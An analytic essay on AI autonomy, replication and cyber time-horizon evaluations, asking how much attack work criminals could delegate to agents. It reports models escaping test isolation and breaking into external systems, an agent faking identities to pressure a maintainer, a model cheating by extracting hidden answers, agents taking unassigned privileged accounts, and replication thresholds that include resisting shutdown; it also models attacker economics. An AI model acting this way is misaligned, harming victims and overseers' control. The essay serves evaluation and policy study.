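# Autonomy and replication tests as measures of what human attackers can delegate to AI agents

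## What the tests measure and what a misuse-only view assumes

An autonomy evaluation tests how much an AI model can accomplish without human help. AI companies, government institutes and independent testers run them. In some, the model has to do work that would take a skilled person hours or days. In others, it has to acquire money or computers, or set up working copies of itself on other machines.

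The people who built these tests were mostly concerned with loss of control, meaning harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes and that nobody can reliably stop. A low score was reassuring because a model that can't work for long on its own or pay for its own servers is unlikely to keep running outside its developer's control.

A test of whether an AI agent can work unaided might also measure how much of an attack a person can delegate to it. Delegating here means handing over a stretch of work and coming back only to brief, approve or check. This use of the tests matters even to people who doubt that AI agents will escape human control, or who rank that danger well below the use of AI by criminals, terrorists and hostile states. A test of self-copying can seem like a waste of money to them, but a criminal also has a use for software that works through the night unattended.

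### Agents, scaffolds and effort

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Testers call this software a scaffold, and the model and scaffold together an AI agent.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe the loop in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes some reasoning and its next action as text. The scaffold carries out that action on a virtual machine, for example by running a command or opening a web page, then adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back. This repeats until the model returns an answer or can make no further progress.

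A score therefore applies to the agent as a whole, and the same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold. Kinniment and colleagues built two of their four agents on the same version of GPT-4. One could do little besides run commands, while the other could also use a browser and hand subtasks to fresh copies of the model. They warned that their results did not set an upper limit on the risk from the underlying model, because someone else might write a better scaffold, build custom tools or fine-tune the model (train it further for the purpose).

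Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability. In a March 2024 protocol, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offered a practical standard under which elicitation is unfinished if another team could quickly and predictably get a better score from the same model. The protocol also covers the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during an attempt. METR wanted a budget worth at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. It also wanted repeated runs, because success can vary a lot between identical attempts.

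These settings matter a good deal for judging the risk from attackers. A tester with a small budget and a crude scaffold may report that a model fails at a task that a patient criminal with more money could get it to complete.

### Three families of test

Tests of long tasks are the most general. METR's protocol sorted tasks by the time a human needs to complete them, with level L covering tasks that take between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes. Level 0 covered quick questions of one to four minutes, level 4 covered roughly a day's work, such as replicating a machine-learning paper, and level 6 covered tasks of 64 to 256 hours. To score a model, testers averaged its success rate within each level, added the averages to get a total L, and converted that total into hours with H = 4^L / 60. The result was an early version of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that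 a model completes at a stated success rate.

Two of METR's own worked examples show that agents with similar overall scores can perform very differently on long tasks. In the first, an agent always succeeds at level 0, succeeds 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time at the next four levels, and never completes anything longer. Its total score is about 3.3, which corresponds to 1.7 hours. In the second, an agent always succeeds at level 0 and succeeds 70%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% of the time at the next six levels, for a total of 3.7, or 2.8 hours. The scores are only about an hour apart, but the first agent never finishes a week-long task, while the second finishes three in ten. Someone planning an attack who can try ten times would much rather have the second agent.

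Tests of resource acquisition and of self-copying are narrower, and testers often bundle them. *RepliBench*, a suite from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has 86 tasks in 20 families and divides replication into obtaining resources, getting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of storage, starting copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running. One resource task in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is to pass a simple identity check with a made-up identity, which a rogue agent would need to do to use ordinary financial services. In a copying task from the same suite, the agent has to deploy a copy of itself across a network of machines, and the testers then check whether the copy can do the same.

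Autonomy and replication tests both descend from work at ARC Evals, which later became METR. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the original proposal to measure autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) dates from July 2023. Kinniment and colleagues counted a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it could, on its own, make money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines, and notice when a plan was failing and try another. They wrote 12 tasks that they judged easier than ARA itself, and the agents of 2023 completed only the easiest of them.

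A system could meet the ARA standard without being able to steal its own weights or escape its developer's control. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left these abilities out because they wanted a measure that would still hold if the weights had leaked or been stolen, in which case malicious people could also retrain the model to improve its performance. Their reasoning included human wrongdoers from the start, and METR's 2024 protocol also allows for a human instigator.

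Hjalmar Wijk, one of the co-authors, soon tried to pin down where ARA begins, in notes that Wijk offered as a rough attempt and no official definition. The threshold has five parts. The system

- earns more money than it spends on its own upkeep,
- buys computing power with it,
- installs copies of itself,
- adapts to obstacles and to changes in the world,
- and hides or defends itself well enough to resist being shut down.

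No laboratory can safely test whether a system would survive a serious attempt to shut it down, or whether it could grow to an enormous size. Wijk therefore asked only whether a system could go from one copy to a few, with plausible resilience to opposition, under generally favourable conditions. The imagined system starts with a machine in an unmonitored data centre, internet access, its own weights and some money, which is roughly what a human sponsor would give it.

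According to the same 2025 paper on self-replication, the AI company Anthropic interpreted the idea with more emphasis on offence. Its version included exploiting software vulnerabilities and deceiving people, as well as gathering resources and surviving without human help.

### Capability and propensity

The tests described so far measure what a model can do when someone tells it to. They don't measure whether it would do any of this unprompted. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a capability, which is something a system can do, from a propensity, which is something it tends to do.

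Kinniment and colleagues tried to measure ability rather than propensity, partly to estimate what malicious people might get from a model if they could retrain it. One of their tasks was a simulated phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part, and the model kept refusing. The human overseers deleted each refusal, wrote in a sentence in which the model agreed to make a plan, and let it continue. They did this ten times in one run, for about 6% of the agent's actions. The run therefore can't show whether GPT-4 would attempt phishing by itself. It is slightly better evidence of what a person with control over the model could have gotten from it in 2023, which was not much, since the agent researched the wrong person.

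A test of propensity needs a different design, because the model must have a real alternative. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives the agent a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which would finish the job. It then sends the agent messages that put it under increasing pressure, and records which tool the agent uses.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to make the setting more ordinary by writing seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent has to submit a computing job before a deadline, either by requesting priority or by using a more privileged account that nobody assigned to it. The researchers varied the conditions in eight ways and ran ten models three times on every combination, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), and two of Google's Gemini models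 accounted for about two thirds of these. When they blocked the official route, so that only the shortcut would complete the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. The researchers class the existing self-replication benchmarks as evidence of ability only.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the risk of losing control of AI as depending on whether systems have the abilities that would undermine human control, and on how often and why they use them. Anyone worried about that risk needs evidence of both. A misuse-only view, which sets aside the fear of systems acting on their own, doesn't need most of the evidence about how often and why, because the attacker supplies the intent. Whether a model could copy itself on request matters just as much under this view, but whether it would ever do so unasked no longer matters.

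Propensity still matters somewhat, though. A tendency to refuse harmful requests counts at least until someone bypasses the refusals or trains them away. An agent that doesn't reliably follow instructions is also less useful to a criminal.

### Who thinks that only misuse matters

The misuse-only risk model is the assumption that severe harm from AI comes only through people who choose harmful goals and use AI to pursue them. A weaker and much more common claim is that misuse is the nearer or more likely danger. Someone who holds the weaker claim might still fund some loss-of-control tests as insurance, but the strict assumption leaves no reason to fund them for that purpose.

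The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor seem the most likely to hold the strict misuse-only view. They argue that AI will spread and change society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they called catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative of the risks that we discuss". Misalignment here means an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user. They were "more concerned about risks that arise from people using AI for their own ends", such as terrorism and cyberwarfare, and granted that "the risk of bioweapons is real".

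Narayanan and Kapoor's view is broader than a misuse-only one. They call a risk speculative when we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero and could find out through more research, which is a reason to keep looking. Their list of serious harms also includes accidents and slow social damage, such as inequality and the decline of the free press, which requires no malicious actor. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan mentioned existential threats to humanity among several predictions about AI and called them "all valid things to worry about", though he expected large effects to take decades.

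They are also lukewarm about testing models for misuse, because whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. In their example of a phishing campaign, every step, from reading public profiles to drafting a persuasive email, is innocent by itself, and only the attacker's own code joins the steps. They would put the main defences outside the model, in email filters and secure browsers, and they complained in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay about how little anyone knows of the way attackers use AI. Still, an autonomy test on a whole chain of steps comes closer to addressing their concern than a test of whether a model will write one phishing email.

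*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute (May 2026), states, "We agree that AI poses misuse risks". It adds that what usually slows the adoption of new technology doesn't slow attackers, because they can skip the years of reorganisation a company needs to make use of AI.

An incident in July 2026 is awkward for the strict view because no human attacker asked for it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an internal security test got around their isolation from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in ways that were misaligned with their assigned tasks. A defender of the strict view can reply that the harm was not severe, or that the real failure was OpenAI's security.

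In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two leading sceptics of AI catastrophe, accept a good part of the second reply. But they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly abilities could improve in fields like cybersecurity. They now want urgent investment in controlling agents. They still deny that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and they would rather name specific risks and deal with each. They single out cyberoffence as urgent because agents can carry it out autonomously.

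In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, the institute's Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, denies that the models have autonomy or intent and blames OpenAI for sidelining basic engineering practice. Her position differs from a strict misuse-only view, which has no room for negligence as a source of severe harm, because a firm that carelessly lets its software do damage has not chosen a harmful goal.

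The weak evidence for loss of control doesn't support the strict misuse-only view either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the existing evaluations and rated the plausibility of such scenarios as weak, but explicitly attributed this rating to the immaturity of the tests, not to a low risk.

None of these writers holds the strict view. It is still a useful premise because it removes the reason most autonomy tests exist, so funding them would need some other justification. Suppose someone accepts the view completely, has no interest in what a model might do unasked, and has a limited budget for finding out what attackers can do with AI. Which of these tests would that person still pay for?

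## The argument that autonomy scores measure delegable work

In an autonomy evaluation, testers choose a goal, such as repairing a server or finding a bug, and record whether the agent achieves it without help. A high score means that the agent can carry out a long task for whoever assigns it. A criminal who assigns a task of similar length and kind should get a similar success rate, so the score is a rough estimate of how much work the criminal could delegate.

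The argument assumes that skill at the testers' tasks carries over to the attacker's tasks, which isn't certain. An agent that can spend a day repairing software may do badly inside a network whose owners are watching for intruders. METR conceded in its March 2024 protocol that the time a person needs for a task is not a great measure of how hard the task is for a model, or of how dangerous the ability is.

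The same protocol targets AI systems that can complete serious harmful tasks from start to finish without people being the bottleneck. METR adds that such a system doesn't have to escape or develop harmful goals, because "the initial instigator can perfectly well be a human actor stealing the model weights". The thief would then prompt or fine-tune the model to do the harmful work. METR wanted the score to help determine, among other things, whether a company could safely possess the weights at all, given the risk of theft or abuse. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework also connected autonomy with large-scale misuse.

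Some of the tasks in METR's suite are attack work. Building a convincing phishing site takes a person one to four hours. One of the longest tasks, at more than 64 hours, is to break into a network and turn its machines into a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under one person's control. Most of the other tasks in the suite are ordinary technical jobs.

METR also listed dangers that its protocol would miss. A model might excel in one narrow scientific field and help someone design a new weapon, or it might give good advice to people trying to engineer a pandemic. Neither model would need to work alone for long. An autonomy score therefore bears only on the work that an attacker would hand over to a model, not on misuse in general.

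### What a human operator gets from each ability

The abilities that would keep a rogue system alive are also useful to a person, though often for more mundane reasons.

Persistence is probably the most valuable ability to delegate. A serious intrusion can last for months, during which skilled people have to keep access to the victim's network, notice when the defenders change something, and decide whether to act or lie low. The time this takes limits how many networks one group can hold at once. An agent that could do this work for weeks would let the group hold more. It could also change its approach when defenders blocked the first one, whereas conventional malware mostly follows fixed instructions until a programmer updates it.

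An agent also needs computers to run on, connections that hide where its commands come from, and replacements when a provider closes an account. A human operator can set these up, but every purchase or login by a person gives investigators something to trace, so the operator might leave the job to the agent even when it would be easy to do by hand.

Agents differ most from hired hackers in how they scale. A criminal group has to find, pay and trust each new recruit, whereas another copy of an agent only needs more computing power. Extra copies help most when the work splits into independent pieces, such as checking thousands of companies for the same weakness, and much less when each step depends on the one before, as in slowly winning one executive's trust. The copies don't all need their own weights, since many lightweight scaffolds can send requests to one central model. Moving hundreds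 of gigabytes of weights to a new machine matters mainly to an operator who expects to lose the old one.

A rogue system would need most of these abilities at once, but a human operator can handle the tasks an agent does badly. An agent that is excellent at intrusion but very bad at paying its bills is poorly equipped to escape human control, but it could still be very useful to a criminal.

### How much labour an agent saves

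A simple model gives a sense of when delegation is worthwhile. Suppose that a person spends b hours briefing the agent and c hours checking the result, and that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. On average it takes 1/p attempts to get one success, so

human time per success = (b + c) / p.

If an expert would need W hours to do the job by hand, delegating saves labour whenever (b + c)/p is less than W, which means p must be greater than (b + c)/W.

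A hypothetical job might replace 20 hours of expert work and need one hour of briefing and one hour of checking per attempt.

| Success rate per attempt | Human hours per success | Expert hours replaced per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 20 | 1 |
| 30% | 6.7 | 3 |
| 60% | 3.3 | 6 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 |

The break-even point is a success rate of 10%. Testers often report time horizons at a 50% success rate, and an agent that succeeds on 30% of 20-hour jobs would have a horizon shorter than 20 hours by that standard. But it would still triple the output of someone who could tolerate the failures.

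Even a perfect agent can't speed up the work more than tenfold in this example, because the person still spends two hours on each job. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives this limit for AI-assisted work in general, showing that the time spent specifying, waiting and checking limits the speedup however good the model is. An attacker whose agent already succeeds 90% of the time would gain more from halving the checking time than from a flawless model.

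*The Futzing Fraction* (2025) uses nearly the same formula for ordinary office work. It adds up the time spent writing a prompt, waiting and checking, plus the price of running the model converted into time. It divides that total by the product of the probability of success and the hours the job would take by hand. A result below 1 means the tool saves time.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, measured some of these quantities. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-4o's work beat the human's only 12.5% of the time, so reviewing and retrying until it won would take more than twice as long as doing the task by hand. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, which made the same approach 1.39 times faster than working unaided. The speedup would be 90-fold if review and failures were not counted.

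According to One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, the newer GPT-5.2 tied with or beat the experts 72% of the time. At that rate, a person who tried the AI once on every seven-hour task and redid the failures by hand would save about three hours per task.

The figures don't transfer directly to crime. The GDPval calculation leaves out the time to write the prompt, which makes delegation look somewhat better than it is. On the other hand, the graders asked whether the AI's work was better than a professional's, but an attacker often needs only something that works.

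Checking can also be much quicker for an attacker, who can test a stolen password just by trying to log in. If one brief serves for every attempt and each check takes six minutes, the human time is b + c/p, or three hours at a success rate of 5%, compared with 40 hours in the table.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* applies similar reasoning to cost. Irregular, which tests AI models' hacking abilities, divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On a challenge involving a misused encryption scheme, a leading model succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so each success cost about $224. On another, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs, at about $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat such challenges as practically solved.

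That conclusion holds only if software can recognise the $224 success. At a success rate of 1.7%, an attacker needs about 59 attempts on average to get one success. If a person had to spend two hours checking each attempt, the checking would take almost 120 hours.

### Failed attempts and unskilled attackers

The formula's most serious omission is the risk that a failed attempt will alert the victim. Irregular says its cost measure suits attackers who try many targets and can move on after a failure. It is much less suited to a skilled group pursuing one well-guarded target, because a failure may warn the defenders or permanently close that way in.

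One more number captures some of this. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt ends the operation. Each attempt then ends in success with probability p, in exposure with probability (1 − p)d, or in a harmless failure that allows another try. The chance of eventually succeeding is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If one failure in five ends the operation, an agent with a 10% success rate per attempt eventually gets in 36% of the time, and one with a 60% rate gets in 88% of the time. If half of failures end it, the figures fall to 18% and 75%. These inputs are again invented, but they show why an agent that only breaks even on labour could be nearly useless against an alert defender, though this matters much less to an attacker with a thousand possible victims.

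Undetected mistakes are another drawback of delegating work to AI. Lijo compares two analysts who use AI to draft a brief with figures from company filings. One checks the draft and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other finishes in six but leaves two wrong figures in it. The second analyst looks more productive only because somebody else has to deal with the errors. If an attacker misses an error, the person who finds it may well be an investigator.

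Lijo also ran an experiment in which one AI system checked another's drafts. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made mistakes a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true error rate, it let none through. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it only suggests how people might behave, but an attacker who trusts an agent too much could easily make the same mistake.

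The formula's use of W also assumes that the attacker could do the work by hand. A novice often can't, so the agent enables a crime that would not otherwise have happened, and hours saved is the wrong measure. But novices are also worse at briefing the agent and checking its work. One Useful Thing argues that subject knowledge raises the chance of success and shortens the checking, because an expert gives better instructions and spots errors sooner. The agent's value therefore depends on the criminal using it, and a test of the agent alone can't measure that value.

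Cost raises a similar problem. METR granted that an agent could be worrying even if it cost far more than a human worker, but thought that its budget of twice the human cost mostly ruled out dangers that depend on agents competing with people on price. That is reasonable for a rogue system that has to earn money to keep running, but less reassuring about a criminal who can't recruit an expert at any wage and might pay ten times the human cost for an agent.

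### If a person can rescue a stuck agent

Autonomy tests may understate how much work an attacker can delegate, because an attacker doesn't have to leave the agent alone. For example, if a 20-hour job has ten steps and an agent completes each one 80% of the time, it will finish the whole job unsupervised in about 11% of attempts, which is the success rate a tester would record. If a person instead spent fifteen minutes checking each attempt at a step and had the agent redo any that failed, the agent would eventually finish every time, provided retries carried no penalty. The job would take 12.5 step attempts on average, or about three hours of the person's time.

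METR had good reason to care about how reliably agents work unattended. Most of its tasks are routine, but a system would have to do them dependably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. An agent that succeeds at each task 10% of the time has almost no chance of completing dozens in a row, but a supervised agent doesn't have to complete them all in a single attempt.

Researchers have mostly built offensive AI systems to run unattended. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covers 47 such systems, which largely operate without human approval, and finds that they fail mainly because they plan badly and lose context. A knowledgeable person could often correct either problem with a sentence or two.

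In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people do step in. They ran a 24-hour university contest with 17 new hacking puzzles and gave 41 participants an AI assistant. The best players told the assistant what they suspected and passed on error messages and other details it couldn't have known. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with little.

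Many participants, however, contributed very little. The most common approach was to paste in the whole puzzle and ask the assistant to solve it. Participants typically returned the output of a suggested command within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same puzzles. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, in about four hours and for less than $100. Human teams still did better at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

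The agents had up to three attempts at each puzzle, most of the participants were undergraduates, and nobody was defending a network. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that adding a person always helps. An expert can probably get more from an agent than it achieves unattended, while a novice may just slow it down.

The best argument for testing agents without help is that helping them uses up the labour that delegation is supposed to save. Three hours of supervision is worthwhile for one valuable break-in, but a hundred such jobs would take 300 hours. A score from unassisted tests is therefore a better measure of what agents can do in attacks on many targets at once than in a single attack directed by an expert. For the single attack, the score is better read as a minimum for what the agent could do with the expert's help.

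### If the attacker already has money, accounts and an identity

A funder concerned only with misuse seems to have little reason to care whether an agent can pass an identity check or rent a server, because a human criminal can do both in an afternoon, using their own bank account or an acquaintance's. A low score on such tasks is reassuring about rogue systems, but it is almost no evidence about the risk from agents that a person supervises.

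I would expect this objection to hold for most single operations.

Doing one setup by hand takes little effort, and the operator can reuse it. The argument is stronger for attackers who work at scale. Someone running hundreds of agents may need hundreds of accounts, plus replacements as providers close them. Setting up each one by hand takes time and leaves a trace. Some of these tests also resemble crimes. Fraudsters want an agent that can get past an identity check with a made-up identity, even if it never needs to pay for a server.

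### If safeguards matter more than ability

To measure a model's full ability, testers often remove the protections that ordinary users face. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes 122 cyber-evaluation runs that UK AISI carried out in July 2026. The developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block hacking requests, were switched off for these runs. UK AISI said these conditions did not reflect how companies offer the models to the public.

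An attacker using a commercial service therefore succeeds less often than the tester reports. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time when it cooperates, but safeguards stop four attempts in five. The attacker then succeeds 12% of the time, and the human time in the earlier example rises from 3.3 hours to almost 17, or somewhat less if the person notices refusals quickly. If the company also bans the account, the attacker may not get a second attempt.

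Safeguards seem to impede inexperienced users most, though. In the contest that Tang and colleagues ran, 91% of the errors caused by the model's safety restrictions occurred in the logs of people with little AI experience. One of them had asked for a target's social security number. The contest was legitimate, so the figure doesn't show how well the restrictions would stop a determined criminal.

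The better reply is that some attackers won't face the company's safeguards at all. Anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open-weight model can run it without the company's filters and retrain it to stop refusing. A test with the safeguards off is realistic for these attackers, and it also gives the company an idea of how much it depends on its safeguards to stop everyone else. A funder concerned only with misuse would want results with the safeguards on and off, and would be right to complain if a company published only one.

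The July runs also provide evidence about how far an attacker can rely on an agent. Ten of them contained unauthorized actions, 19 in all. In the most serious case, according to *Deviant Machines*, an agent created fake identities to persuade the real maintainer of a software project to approve its code, but the maintainer refused. Some criminals would welcome such initiative, but a spy who needed to stay unnoticed would not, and a plain success rate doesn't reflect that difference.

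### If direct tests of misuse make general ones redundant

One objection is that someone worried about hacking could test hacking directly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gives this objection some support. It reports a strong correlation between agents' general reasoning ability and their success on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string of text. If the two rise together, a funder who already pays for the direct test may learn little from the general one.

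In the same experiments, the agents solved easy and moderate challenges quickly but consistently failed those that required long-term planning, and they rarely recovered after a first mistake. Newer models have probably overcome some of these limits. But a funder who wants to know whether an agent can sustain a long operation has to test it on long tasks, because an hour-long puzzle can't show this.

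General tests also cover work that nobody has thought to test as part of an attack. A fraud ring needs software, research and record-keeping, and testers can't write a separate benchmark for every crime. A general score can give early warning that agents are becoming useful for such work, even if it can't show which crimes they will help with first.

That is a reason to keep some general tests, but not to prefer them. For a specific, well-understood danger such as network intrusion, a long test of the actual attack is better evidence than a long test of ordinary programming, because it doesn't depend on programming skill carrying over to the attack.

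## Tests of how long a task an agent can complete

METR publishes time horizons mostly for software work, and UK AISI publishes them for hacking. Both organisations start by timing people on tasks. Comparing their results gives some idea of how well a general test can substitute for a test of attack skills.

### From human times to a horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own checks of the task.

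An agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. Short tasks usually go well and long ones often don't, so METR fits a smooth curve to the results. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, this is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, which is equivalent to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the predicted success rate, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8, which equals h / 4^(1/β).

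An eight-hour horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

METR's 2024 rule, H = 4^L / 60, needed no fitted curve, because L is the sum of the agent's average success rates at each difficulty level. For the agent with the 1.7-hour horizon described earlier, L was 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34.

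An imaginary agent that completes every task in levels 0, 1 and 2 and nothing longer has an L of 3 and an H of 64 minutes, which is where level 3 begins. For a real agent, failures on the easier levels cancel out successes on the harder ones. Ten extra percentage points at any one level raise H by about 15%. A rise in H therefore doesn't show whether the agent got better at five-minute puzzles or month-long jobs, a difference that would matter a great deal to an attacker.

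METR introduced the fitted curve in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January of that year. The long-run doubling time barely changed, but the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 days, a little over four months.

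### UK AISI's cyber version

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses self-contained tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates of how long they would take, which could be too high or too low.

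UK AISI focuses on an 80% success rate and stops each attempt after 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. With that limit, it estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks similar to those in the suite that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The change raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. The February estimate rests on few models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out.

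UK AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens is very tight. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so a run at the cap would cost roughly $2. METR's 2024 standard of at least twice the cost of human labour would allow at least $2,400 for a job that takes an expert eight hours at $150 an hour. UK AISI keeps the cap to compare models over time, and acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. For a criminal with a few thousand dollars to spend, UK AISI's time horizons are best read as a minimum.

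A criminal who wants to avoid being monitored by an AI company would probably choose an open-weight model. UK AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, that lag gives the best open-weight models between a third and just over half of the frontier time horizon. This estimate assumes steady growth, but two closed models released in April 2026 were already well above the trend.

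### Models that outran the tests

UK AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt with the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once UK AISI lifted it.

To find a model's 80% horizon, testers need tasks long enough for it to start failing. If a model completes every task up to 12 hours long, its success rate might fall to 80% at 15 hours or at 150, and the results fit either almost equally well. UK AISI therefore couldn't tell whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and without the cap it couldn't calculate horizons at all.

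METR had the same trouble with software. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by METR's Ajeya Cotra, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. There are few tasks at the longest lengths, and the figures for how long they take humans are more often guesses than those for shorter tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

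Cheating made the next measurement even harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

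The 11.3-hour figure seems the most sensible of the three for judging how much work a person could hand over, because an agent that fakes success for a tester may also fake it for a criminal. A criminal might still see some of this cheating as a useful skill, since it involved breaking into files the testers had tried to hide.

Short hacking tests have also become too easy to show a model's limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved all 22 of the short, single-objective challenges that Irregular reported. It also solved 7 of 11 scenarios that required a complete attack, but only 19 of 197 challenges in a newer suite called FrontierCyber.

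Tests like these can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar partly because both scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks used to compare them. Newer, harder benchmarks showed that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw).

METR responded by adding longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

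METR also added tasks that depend more on judgment, and the models did much worse at them. One task was to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Attacks involve both work that is easy to check, such as finding out whether a stolen password works, and work that takes judgment, such as choosing a victim or deciding how much ransom to demand. If this weakness at judgment carries over to crime, a person would keep those decisions and delegate most of the technical work in between.

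### Software horizons and hacking horizons

Hacking and software horizons have grown at similar speeds. UK AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% software horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, compared with 4.7 months for its own cyber tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran an independent study of offensive security with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, so the skills compared overlap somewhat, but most of the tasks are different.

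The horizons themselves are much further apart. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks and about three hours in the Lyptus study. Some of that gap is due to the token limit rather than the model's ability. Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task, and when it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex more, that model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

In an earlier measurement, from June 2025, Peters (2025) applied METR's approach to five hacking benchmarks, giving each model one attempt at each task. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months. At that pace, it would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. The Lyptus figure was ten times that. Most of the difference probably comes from the change in method, though models may also have improved faster than the trend.

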